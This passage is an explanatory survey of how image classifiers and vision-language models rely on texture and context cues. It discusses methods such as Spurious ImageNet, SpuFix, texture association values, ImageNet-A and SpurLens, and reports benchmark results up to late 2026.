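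The researchers examined only five features per category, and they found spurious ones more often in fourth and fifth place than higher up. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) reports that an extension of this approach to all of ImageNet found no spurious cue for nearly two-thirds of the categories. *SpurLens* itself automates the search for spurious cues in models that combine vision and language.

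### The hummingbird feeder

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for combinations of features instead of single ones. The hummingbird shows how their method works:

1. They multiplied each of a network's 2,048 features by its weight for "hummingbird", for every training photograph of a hummingbird.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the combinations that varied most among these photographs. Each combination, or component, adds to or subtracts from the hummingbird logit. One component was high for photographs with a feeder.
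3. For each of the 128 most variable components, they started with a plain grey image and adjusted it to increase that component. They kept the ten components whose images got the highest probability for "hummingbird". For the feeder component, the grey image turned into a feeder with no bird.
4. A researcher examined these images together with training photographs and heat maps, and marked components that showed something other than the bird. A second person checked the result.
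5. They searched for real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds and tested them on four networks.

All four networks labelled the resulting photographs "hummingbird", including some that showed bees on the feeder, although "bee" is an ImageNet category. Many of the photographs the search first found showed red flowers, which share features with the flower-like parts of a feeder.

Marking components took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and yielded 322 spurious components in 233 categories. For 100 of these categories, the researchers then collected 75 photographs per category that contained the cue but not the object, and called the collection Spurious ImageNet. It includes "leopard", so standard networks use that label for some photographs without a leopard. The earlier search using Singla and Feizi's method had found no spurious cue for leopards or hummingbirds.

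The photographs in Spurious ImageNet can't show how often these errors happen, because the researchers kept only those that at least two of the four networks got wrong. In a smaller test, they instead gathered ten photographs of feeders without looking at any network's answers, and the network they had used for the search labelled six of them "hummingbird". Ten photographs are too few for a precise rate, but the error is clearly not rare for that network.

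Once a component is known, its effect can be limited without retraining. Suppose a photograph of an empty feeder gets a hummingbird logit of 9, the sum of a constant 4, −1 from a component for the bird and 6 from the feeder component. The researchers' correction, SpuFix, sets any positive contribution from the feeder component to 0, which lowers the logit to 3. If the next category has a logit of 7, the classifier chooses that category instead. A photograph of a real hummingbird at a feeder might get 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, which SpuFix would lower to 9, still enough for the right label. In the test with ten feeders, SpuFix reduced the errors from six to three.

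For each network, the researchers calculated how often a real example of a category gets a higher probability for its label than a photograph with only the cue. A score of 1 means always, and 0.5 is what a random ranking would give. These are averages over the 100 categories:

| Network | Original | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet only | 0.803 | 0.819 |
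| Vision transformer, ImageNet only | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-21K first | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-21K first | 0.917 | 0.925 |

ImageNet-21K has separate categories for some of the cues, including bird feeders, which may be why training on it helps. But a network can score well and still make many errors. If every real quill gets a probability of 95% and every page of handwriting gets 60%, the score is a perfect 1 although the network labels all the pages "quill". The ConvNeXt-L first trained on ImageNet-21K scored 0.93 for quills but still mislabelled more than 70% of the handwriting.

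Both searches could miss the problem with the sofa. In each, people looked for features that respond to something other than the object. A jaguar's rosettes are part of the jaguar, so people would rightly label a rosette feature as core, even though it could make the network mistake a sofa with rosette-print upholstery for a jaguar. These methods are good at finding context cues, but finding surface patterns that cause errors on other objects requires a different test.

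### Textures without objects

One way to look for such patterns is to show a network nothing but textures. Hoak and McDaniel (2024), in *Explorations in Texture Learning*, gave a ResNet-50 5,640 pictures of 47 kinds of texture and recorded which of the 1,000 ImageNet labels it chose. These are some of the most frequent answers:

| Texture | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | honeycomb, 73.1% | chain mail, 7.1% |
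| Striped | zebra, 38.1% | tiger, 16.9% |
| Polka-dotted | bib, 24.7% | Windsor tie, 12.5% |
| Blotchy | velvet, 16.4% | ant, 5.8% |
| Scaly | honeycomb, 13.5% | tile roof, 7.1% |

The link between polka dots and bibs is the most useful finding, because few people would have thought to test for it. When Hoak and McDaniel looked through ImageNet's training photographs of bibs, they soon found several with polka dots. The result for scales is also unexpected, because the three most frequent labels included no fish or reptile.

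No big cat was among the top three for dotted, polka-dotted, blotchy or flecked pictures either, so spots in general are not enough for this network to classify a picture as a jaguar.

Some of the associations are less striking than they look. The honeycombed pictures range from bathroom tiles to actual honeycombs, for which "honeycomb" is the correct label. The network also had to assign an object label to every picture, so a label it assigns 13.5% of the time may only be the least bad match.

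*Err on the Side of Texture* (Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel, 2024) extended the method to 362,880 artificial pictures of 56 textures. A ResNet-50 labeled more than 25,000 of them, about 7%, with over 96% confidence. These textures were sufficient for a label, in the sense used for the sofa.

To rank the associations, the researchers defined the Texture Association Value. For a texture *t* and an object label *o*,

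TAV(*t*, *o*) = *P*(*o* | *t*) × (1 − *H*(*t*)) × *P*(*t* | *o*) × (1 − *H*(*o*)).

Here *P*(*o* | *t*) is the share of the texture's pictures that get the label, and *P*(*t* | *o*) is the share of the pictures with that label that show the texture. *H* is entropy, a measure of spread calculated by multiplying each share *p* by −log₂ *p* and adding the results. *H*(*t*) is 0 if all pictures of a texture get the same label and 1 if they are split evenly between two labels. *H*(*o*) measures how widely a label is spread across textures. The value is therefore high only when a texture and a label appear almost exclusively with each other.

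Here is an invented example with two textures and two labels:

| | Labelled "zebra" | Labelled "bib" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 striped pictures | 90 | 10 |
| 100 dotted pictures | 0 | 100 |

For stripes and "zebra", the value is 0.9 × (1 − 0.47) × 1 × (1 − 0) = 0.48. For dots and "bib", it is 1 × (1 − 0) × 0.91 × (1 − 0.44) = 0.51. For stripes and "bib", it is only 0.003.

With more labels, the formula as printed can wrongly give a positive value for two widely scattered sets of answers. A texture spread evenly over four labels has an entropy of 2, which makes the second factor −1. If the last factor is also negative, the result is positive. Dividing each entropy by its largest possible value would prevent this.

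A high value doesn't show that an association is harmful. As Hoak and colleagues point out, a classifier may need the grid pattern to tell a waffle from a pancake, but an apron may or may not have a paisley print. The method also detects only associations with textures in the collection. The 47 kinds of texture in the first study didn't include a coat of rosettes, so anyone interested in jaguars would have to add one.

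### Photographs that networks get wrong

Another approach is to collect photographs that networks get wrong and look for patterns among them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) did this for 200 ImageNet categories in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They chose categories that are easy to tell apart, so a typical error would be labeling a Persian cat a candle rather than confusing two breeds of terrier. Their collection of 7,500 photographs is called ImageNet-A.

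They downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users had already named what was in them. Two ResNet-50s then classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded it if either network got any crop right or gave the correct label a probability above 15%. They also limited each type of confusion to 15 examples, then chose clear photographs of a single category by hand. For dragonflies, this left:

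| Stage | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Downloaded | 81,413 |
| Both networks wrong | 8,925 |
| After limiting repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| Chosen by hand | 80 |

The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17%, whereas ordinary networks score at least 90% on normal photographs of the same categories. The ResNet-50's score is low partly because a ResNet-50 was used to select the photographs, but networks that weren't used to select them made many of the same errors. DenseNet-121 scored about 2%, and a vision transformer called DeiT-base scored 28.2%.

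After going through tens of thousands of candidates, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of mistake. Networks mistook thin radiating lines for harvestmen, and seemed to rely too much on colour and texture in photographs of dragonflies. They also associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and feeders with hummingbirds. Their labels for successive frames of a swimming alligator included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel". These observations are informal and have no counts, so they are better for suggesting causes than for comparing how common they are.

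The filter also excludes some errors that users should worry about. If a network recognises cows only by the grass around them, it still labels an ordinary photograph of a cow in a field correctly, so the photograph never enters the collection.

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes an alternative called ObjectNet, whose makers had people take photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The pictures are unusual by design, and their selection does not depend on one network's mistakes.

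### Does texture explain ImageNet-A?

Hoak and colleagues report that over 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A contain a texture other than the one most common for the true label, and conclude that classifiers misclassify these photographs because of texture bias.

The problem is that the researchers inferred each photograph's texture from the network's own output. They compared the network's 1,000 label probabilities for the photograph with the association values of each texture, then assigned the texture with the most similar pattern across the labels. They did not measure the textures in the pixels or ask people to name them.

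In the example with stripes and dots, suppose a network gives a photograph a 90% probability for "zebra" and 10% for "bib". On the researchers' similarity scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the photograph scores 0.99 for stripes and 0.11 for dots, so the method reports stripes. It would report stripes for any photograph with these probabilities, including one of a sofa, whether the network had used the stripes, the outline of a horse or the savanna.

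The result for ImageNet-A is thus close to circular. The photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and the ResNet-50 that Hoak and colleagues tested got 0.00% right. Its probabilities for a misclassified dragonfly will seldom resemble its usual ones for dragonflies, so the texture inferred from them will seldom be the usual one either, even if the background caused every error.

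The figure is even less impressive when compared with chance. If the method had picked one of the 56 textures at random, it would have disagreed with the true label's texture 55 times out of 56, or 98% of the time. The chance rate may be lower because some textures are more common than others, but over 90% disagreement is still not surprising on images the network got wrong.

Hoak and colleagues found that networks were up to 67 percentage points more accurate on ordinary photographs that had the usual texture for their category. But the researchers were more likely to infer the usual texture when a network answered correctly, so some of this gap comes from their method.

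The researchers checked the inferred textures against people's judgments. Ten graduate students looked at photographs and chose between the inferred texture and three random ones. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the method captures something about visible texture. Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed".

But these photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, which the network usually classifies correctly. If it recognises a dog by its head, the method may still infer "hairy", and a person will agree because dogs are hairy. The check doesn't show that the network used the hair, or that the inferred textures are correct for photographs it misclassified.

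Training results also count against texture as the main explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on repainted photographs, which makes texture uninformative, raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph over another, raised accuracy to 7.3%, and training first on ImageNet-21K raised it to 11.4%. If misleading texture caused nine out of ten errors, we would expect a larger gain from the repainted photographs. This result isn't decisive, because a network that stops following texture may make a different mistake on the same hard photograph.

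Some of the errors look like texture errors. Hoak and colleagues show several photographs of unrelated objects with very similar surfaces, all of which a ResNet-50 labelled "honeycomb". To find out how many errors are due to texture, researchers could ask people to name the textures in ImageNet-A without knowing the network's answers. They could then replace those textures and count how many labels changed.

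### Changing one cue at a time

Editing a photograph gives more direct evidence about a cue, because everything else can stay the same. Hendrycks and colleagues changed the colours of a photograph that a network had confidently labelled "banana". The network then gave the correct label, so that mistake depended on the original colours.

In a recent example with texture, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) repaints the photographs in TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, at three strengths. A number called alpha sets how much of the original texture the new style replaces. In the earlier example of repainting, a feature map's values changed from 1 and 3 to 6 and 14. With an alpha of 0.5, they would change only half as much, to 3.5 and 8.5.

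Accuracy as the edits get stronger measures how much a network relies on the original texture. The study also includes a set of images in which each object has the texture of another category, to measure whether networks favor texture or shape. On that set, standard networks mostly classified objects by texture, while networks trained with guidance from language used shape much more often. As with other repainted pictures, the edits don't isolate texture completely.

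An edit can instead add a suspected cue. Neuhaus and colleagues used an image generator to add the cue for one category to photographs of something else. Adding graffiti was enough to produce the label "freight car", and adding a jet of water produced "fireboat", even though no part of a train or boat was visible.

However, at each step of these edits, the generator also received a signal about which changes would raise the probability of the target label, so it might have made small changes that affect the network but that people don't notice. A fairer test would add graffiti to one copy of the image without using the classifier, and add something irrelevant of the same size to another copy. If both edits change the label equally often, the graffiti is not the cause.

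### Auditing a big-cat classifier

For a classifier that has to tell jaguars, leopards and cheetahs apart and reject everything else, a practical check could go as follows:

1. **List suspected cues.** Make explanation maps for a random sample of right and wrong answers, and examine the main features for each cat. Run pictures of textures through the classifier, including rosettes and solid spots. Write down specific suspicions, such as "rosettes on any object" or "branches behind the animal".
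2. **Collect the cue without the cat.** Photograph or search for printed sofas, coats and cushions, as well as empty trees and savanna. Do not look at the classifier's answers while choosing. If it makes no errors on 300 such pictures, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce such a clean result only about 5% of the time.
3. **Collect the cat without the cue.** Useful examples are black jaguars, whose rosettes are hard to see, and cats in zoos or on snow. Keep whole camera sites out of the training set, so that familiar scenery can't help.
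4. **Edit matched pictures.** Besides the earlier comparison of spotted and plain sofas and cats, try a sofa with the same rosettes in blue and one with a different pattern in a jaguar's colours.
5. **Report each group separately.** Give the error rate for printed furniture next to the overall accuracy.
6. **Retest after any correction.** Use new sofas and new prints, because a classifier that has trained on the old ones may have memorised them.

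## Texture and context errors in models that combine vision and language

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together and answers in text. If someone asks what Khurshudov's photograph shows, it can reply "a sofa with a jaguar print". CaffeNet could not give that answer because it had to choose one of 1,000 names, so part of its error came from the answer format. But CaffeNet also ranked the jaguar above the couch, and a VLM can make a similar mistake by describing a jaguar lying down.

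Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder, often the one from CLIP, turns each patch of the picture into features. A small network called a projector converts these features into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model then writes an answer based on the converted features and the user's question. Errors about texture and context can start in the encoder, which may lose the sofa's shape, or in the language model, which may fail to use the shape information it receives.

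### How the answer format changes the score

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave VLMs photographs from ImageNet and compared three ways of asking for a label:

- **Multiple choice:** the model picks one of four names.
- **Full list:** the prompt contains all 1,000 names, and the model has to give one of them.
- **Free answer:** the model names the object in its own words, and a separate program finds the category whose name is closest in meaning.

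They tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the same 625 photographs with different sets of wrong options. These are its scores against the original ImageNet labels:

| Wrong options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three random names | 99.6% |
| Three names that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one | 90.7% |
| All 999 other names | 74.7% |

A multiple-choice test with random wrong answers would almost never catch the sofa error. If each question draws three wrong answers from the 999 available, "jaguar" appears in about one question in 333. A model choosing between a couch, a teapot, a violin and a lighthouse will get the couch right however much the spots affect it.

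Free answers avoid this problem, but turning them into labels creates another. Some earlier studies simply searched each answer for the names of categories. In "a sofa with a jaguar print", such a search would find "jaguar" but not the couch, because ImageNet calls that category "studio couch, day bed". It would record Khurshudov's error for a correct answer. Comparing meanings, as Kisel and colleagues did, is more forgiving. With that method, two of the four models that they tested in both formats did better with free answers than with the full list:

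| Model | Free answer | Full list | Answers outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 81.3% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 76.7% | 71.4% | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 70.6% | 52.8% | 26.8% |
| InternVL3.5 | 68.2% | 72.4% | 0.9% |

These figures come from 31,250 photographs that the researchers had relabelled to allow several correct labels per picture. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on the same photographs differs by 18 percentage points between the two formats. Much of the difference comes from the answers outside the list, shown in the last column, which count as wrong under the full-list rule.

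An answer outside the list can be better than anything on it. GPT-4o answered "seagull" for a photograph whose original label was "breakwater". ImageNet has no category for seagulls, and the people who relabelled the picture chose "albatross" and "mountain". GPT-4o gave an answer outside the list for 16.4% of photographs that show nothing from the 1,000 categories, three times its overall rate.

The new labels also raised GPT-4o's best score from 76.4% to 82.4%, while a leading classifier trained on ImageNet stayed at 90%. One reason is that nearly 38% of the relabelled photographs show objects from more than one category. The study can't show how well VLMs tell a jaguar from a leopard, because the researchers left out most wild animals that only an expert can distinguish.

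### Shape and texture in the earlier VLMs

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* tested VLMs from 2023 and early 2024 on the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues. In one task, the models chose from a lettered list of the 16 categories. In the other, the prompt was "Describe the image. Keep your response short", and a program matched each description to a category.

On the multiple-choice task, *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* reports shape-bias scores between 53% and 74% for every model except GPT-4V, which scored 48%. A widely used CLIP encoder without a language model scored about 60%, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 22%, and people scored 96%. Although the score has weaknesses, all the vision-language models except GPT-4V gave the shape label more often than the texture label on images where a ResNet-50 usually gives the texture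 label.

The language model seems to contribute little. Models that could do both tasks averaged 61.6% for multiple choice and 63.9% for descriptions, close to the encoder's own score. The study also compared 11 VLMs directly with their own encoders. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction, and they ranged from a drop of 9.5 points to a rise of 7.4.

A VLM does not simply repeat its encoder's answers, though. To compare the two, the researchers used error consistency, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *A* is the share of images on which two systems are both right or both wrong, and *E* is the share expected by chance, then

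error consistency = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

Here "right" means giving the shape label. If two systems each do so for half of the images, *E* is 0.5, and agreement on 90% of the images gives a consistency of 0.8. The VLMs' values ranged from 0.51 to 0.79, so even the closest pair disagreed on roughly one image in ten.

The descriptions are most relevant to the sofa because a model could have mentioned both cues, as in "a cat with the skin of an elephant", though the models seldom did. A second language model counted how many of the 16 categories each description mentioned. Depending on the VLM, 2% to 21% of the descriptions mentioned more than one category, and 11% to 60% mentioned none. The request for a short response probably discouraged some models from mentioning the second cue, and a phrase like "wrinkled grey skin" would not count as naming an elephant.

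The multiple-choice answers were similarly one-sided. In the three models whose probabilities the researchers could examine, one option usually received nearly all the probability. The shape and the texture were LLaVA-NeXT 7B's two most probable options in only 18% of cases. The researchers infer that the language model effectively discards the other cue. That may be too strong, since softmax can turn a moderate difference in logits into near certainty, and changing the question recovered some of the missing texture answers.

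### Asking a model to use a different cue

Changing a ResNet's preference for texture or shape requires new training, but a user can simply prompt a VLM to "identify the primary texture in the image". *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* tested this and similar prompts, then had a language model repeatedly write new ones, using the resulting scores as feedback. InternVL-Chat 1.1 scored 68% with a neutral question and from 49% to 72% with the prompts, so they could move it about 19 points towards texture but only about 4 towards shape. Total accuracy on the two cues hardly changed.

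The researchers searched for these prompts on the same images they used to measure the effect, so the range may be narrower on new images. Instructions have a limited effect on people too. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore the shapes, the participants still scored about 70%.

The study's first author later led a broader investigation with newer models. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, made seven kinds of conflict image, each combining pictures of different objects:

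- Two pictures side by side.
- Two pictures one above the other.
- One picture partly covering another.
- Three pictures in the red, green and blue channels of one image.
- The coarse detail of one picture with the fine detail of another.
- The Fourier amplitude of one picture with the phase of another. The amplitude records how strong each wave-like pattern in a picture is, and the phase records where its light and dark bands fall.
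- A picture with the name of a different object written across it.

None of these sets texture against shape. The covered picture is also not a background scene around an object. The conflict between coarse and fine detail comes closest to testing texture, because small surface patterns consist of fine detail. But sharp outlines do too, and a jaguar's larger blotches remain visible in the coarse version.

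People and models answered questions about the same images. The table shows how often answers that matched one of the cues matched the one in the first column. For Qwen3.5-9B, it also gives the share when the researchers tried to make the model use that cue, either with the best prompt they found or with the "steering tokens" explained below:

| Cue | People | Neutral question | Best prompt | Steering tokens |
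|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left picture | 51% | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Written word | 33% | 12% | 99% | 98% |
| Covering picture | 60% | 53% | 68% | 99% |
| Covered picture | 41% | 47% | 63% | 97% |
| Coarse detail | 80% | 56% | 63% | 99% |
| Fine detail | 21% | 44% | 58% | 87% |
| Green channel | 71% | 47% | 49% | 86% |
| Blue channel | 9% | 20% | 29% | 30% |
| Amplitude | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

People favoured coarse detail far more than any of the models did, the highest of which reached 61%. Viewing conditions may explain part of this difference, since fine detail is hard to see in a small or distant picture.

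Prompts worked almost perfectly for position and written words, partly for covering and detail, and hardly at all for colour channels and amplitude. Five worked examples in the prompt were generally even less effective. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, chose the bottom picture 95% of the time whether the correct picture in the examples was the bottom or the top one.

To find out why prompts fail, Gavrikov and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the objects from the features at each layer. For the cues that prompts controlled well, accuracy peaked at 96 to 99%. It never exceeded 86% for covering, 72% for detail, 62% for amplitude and phase, or 49% for the colour channels. A prompt can only help the language model use information that reaches it in a usable form, so weak features would explain the failures. However, this is a correlation across seven conflicts, and a simple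 classifier may miss information that the language model could use.

Steering tokens avoid the need to put the request into words. The researchers added 32 sets of adjustable numbers to the encoder's input, alongside the picture's patches, and trained only those numbers. The rest of the VLM stayed fixed. For most cues, the loss for each image was

−ln(*p*) − 5 ln(*q*),

where *p* is the probability of the object that carries the desired cue and *q* is the total probability of all objects in the image. If the desired object has a probability of 0.6 and the other object has 0.3, then *q* is 0.9 and the loss is 0.51 + 0.53 = 1.04. The second term discourages the model from naming something that isn't there.

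The tokens worked on categories that were not in their training images. They raised the share for coarse detail from 56% to 99%, so the encoder must have been able to extract that information, even though a prompt could not get the model to use it. The same method might make a VLM follow an object's shape, but that would not necessarily make it more accurate on ordinary photographs. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

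### Fire hydrants with and without a street

Language creates a new kind of context error. A classifier with a fixed list names one object, but a user can ask a vision-language model whether a particular object is present. The surroundings may lead the model to answer yes when the object is missing.

Hosseini and colleagues measured the effect of context in *SpurLens* by dividing photographs into four groups. For fire hydrants and roads, the groups are hydrants on roads, hydrants elsewhere, roads without hydrants, and pictures with neither. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of the hydrants in street scenes but 83% of those in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it was seven times as likely to report one in a street scene as in an unrelated picture.

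The method finds such cues automatically:

1. GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear with an object, and further questions remove unsuitable ones, including parts of the object itself.
2. A detection program ranks photographs by how clearly each suggested cue appears in them.
3. The VLM answers three versions of the question "Is the object there?" for the photographs at the top and bottom of the ranking.
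4. For each object, the researchers keep the cue with the largest difference between the two groups.

These are the averages for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of labelled object:

| Model | Object recognised, cue present | Object recognised, cue absent | Missing object reported, cue present | Missing object reported, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |
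| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |

LLaVA's strongest cue for the word "bird" was a feeder. Similarly, on ImageNet, ordinary classifiers labelled empty feeders "hummingbird".

The gaps in the table are maximums, because the method keeps the strongest cue for each object, so some gap would remain even if no cue had any effect. Suppose a model recognises an object in 90% of photographs, whatever else they show. Two random groups of 100 photographs would typically differ by about four points, and the largest of ten such differences would average six or seven. GPT-4o-mini's gap of 20 points is far above that, but Qwen3.5's gap of 10.5 is closer to it. Hosseini and colleagues did compare their results with random rankings and concluded that the cues they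 found were statistically significant.

Photographs without the usual cue may also be harder for other reasons. In another test, the researchers removed the object by deleting its patches from the encoder's input. Qwen2-VL still reported the missing object in 35% of the COCO pictures with the cue and 15% of those without it. But the missing patches may have revealed the object's outline, as in the jaguar photographs with the animal blacked out.

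Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. When Hosseini and colleagues told Qwen2-VL which cue was most likely to mislead it, false reports in the presence of misleading cues fell from 9.5% to 4.8%, but recognition of real objects without their usual cue also fell, from 91.9% to 88.9%. Having the model describe the picture first reduced false reports to 4.0% but lowered recognition to 82.3%. The prompts seem to have made the model less likely to say yes in general, rather than better at separating the object from its surroundings.

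At least some of the dependence is already in the encoder's features. Simple classifiers trained on those features, without a language model, had an average gap of about six points on Hard ImageNet, similar to Qwen2-VL's. Better instructions alone are therefore unlikely to remove the dependence.

Like the earlier searches for spurious features, SpurLens would miss the sofa's print, because it looks only for things separate from the object.

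### A test built from GPT-4o's mistakes

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from actual errors, so it included surface patterns as well as context. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures incorrectly. It then attributed 1,717 of these mistakes to spurious cues, and people agreed in 194 cases.

For each of the 194 suspected correlations, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in both sets. For example, to test whether a model wrongly says it's raining because someone is carrying an umbrella, one set would show a sunny day with an umbrella and the other a sunny day without one. The researchers kept a correlation if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for at least one of three models. This left 124 correlations, each with one original picture and ten generated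 pictures that contain the cue.

The cases fall into six categories. In the largest (37%), the most conspicuous thing in the picture leads the model to a wrong answer. Another 33% involve objects that usually appear together, as when a model describes someone walking with ski poles as skiing. Smaller categories cover the background and physical properties such as texture and material. In one background case, a lake led a model to describe a person nearby as wet. In one case involving physical properties, a model mistook a scarf for a stuffed toy, an error similar to the one with the sofa.

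Yang and colleagues tested 15 VLMs, and none scored above 37.9% on the original pictures. Random guessing would score 40.7%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Other questions from the same sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
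| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |

The scores on the original pictures are misleadingly low because the test includes only questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong. GPT-4o scored 15.3% because it happened to get some of them right on another attempt. As with ImageNet-A, the selection probably lowers other models' scores too, though by less.

The generated pictures are a fairer test, since GPT-4o had not already failed on each of them. But they include only cases in which the cue had a large effect on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. The results for o3 are more informative because it was not used to select the cases. Its accuracy was 35 points lower on generated pictures with the cue than on other questions. The other questions may be easier for unrelated reasons, so the cue may not explain the whole difference.

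A warning about spurious cues helped more here than in *SpurLens*. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures from 16% to 42% and lowered its accuracy on other questions by only two points. Further training had a larger effect. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated pictures for some of the correlations raised its accuracy on original pictures for the remaining correlations from 35% to 78%, but lowered its accuracy on other questions from 81% to 67%.

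Yang and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that models can learn a general skill of ignoring misleading cues. The model may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer. That rule would work well on questions where the obvious answer is always wrong but hurt performance elsewhere, as the drop of 14 points suggests. Mixing ordinary questions into the training reduced the drop to 7 points, and the model still scored 65% on the original pictures, so it can at least partly learn when to apply the rule.

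All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the figures say little about how often the strongest current models make these mistakes.

### The strongest models of late 2026

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions, 58% of which include a picture, come in 136 groups of four close variants. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

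The best five models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered all four variants correctly on all four tries in 86% of the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were spread at random, it would have gotten all 16 answers right in only 70% of the groups. It did so in 92%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

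Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers from the 18 models. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all wrong answers and miscounting for 23%, leaving 19% for other visual errors. The two main causes have no obvious connection with texture or background. In 16% of the failures, something in the picture was partly hidden or overlapped something else. These percentages are approximate because another language model assigned the causes, and a second one agreed with it in 84% of cases.

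These results don't show that texture and context errors have disappeared. The exam has categories for counting, reading, colours, charts, arrows and spatial relations, but none for naming an object, so a model has few chances to mistake a sofa for a jaguar. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of several slightly older models had got wrong, so the causes of error are typical of the exam rather than of everyday use.

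More reasoning is unlikely to fix these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, the share of groups with all 16 answers right rose from 55% to 98% for mathematics and step-by-step procedures, but only from 67% to 70% for vision. If the features that reach the language model contain too little information about the object's shape, longer reasoning may not help.

A puzzle picture in Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, suggests that something like the sofa error can still happen. It shows a panda hidden in zigzag stripes, and the question is "What animal is in the image?" People who checked the benchmark's questions could solve them, but four leading models failed on all three attempts:

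| Model | Answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | cat, cat, tiger |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | cat, cat, cat |
| Seed-Evolving | tiger, tiger, fox |
| Kimi K2.6 | tiger, cat, tiger |

According to the benchmark, the models used local cues, such as ear shape and stripe colour, without combining them into the outline of a panda. The answer "tiger" would fit a preference for the striped surface, but "cat" could just as well come from the ears, which are a local shape. Su and colleagues caution that such examples don't establish what causes an error or how common it is. They also removed questions that current models answered reliably, so the remaining failures are not typical.

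The wording of the question also matters. "What animal is in the image?" is a reasonable question about a picture of a hidden panda, but it would rule out the correct answer for the sofa. A fair version of Khurshudov's test would ask what the picture shows and repeat the question several times. It would also need new photographs, because the original picture and discussion of it have been online since 2015, and a current model may have learned the answer from them.
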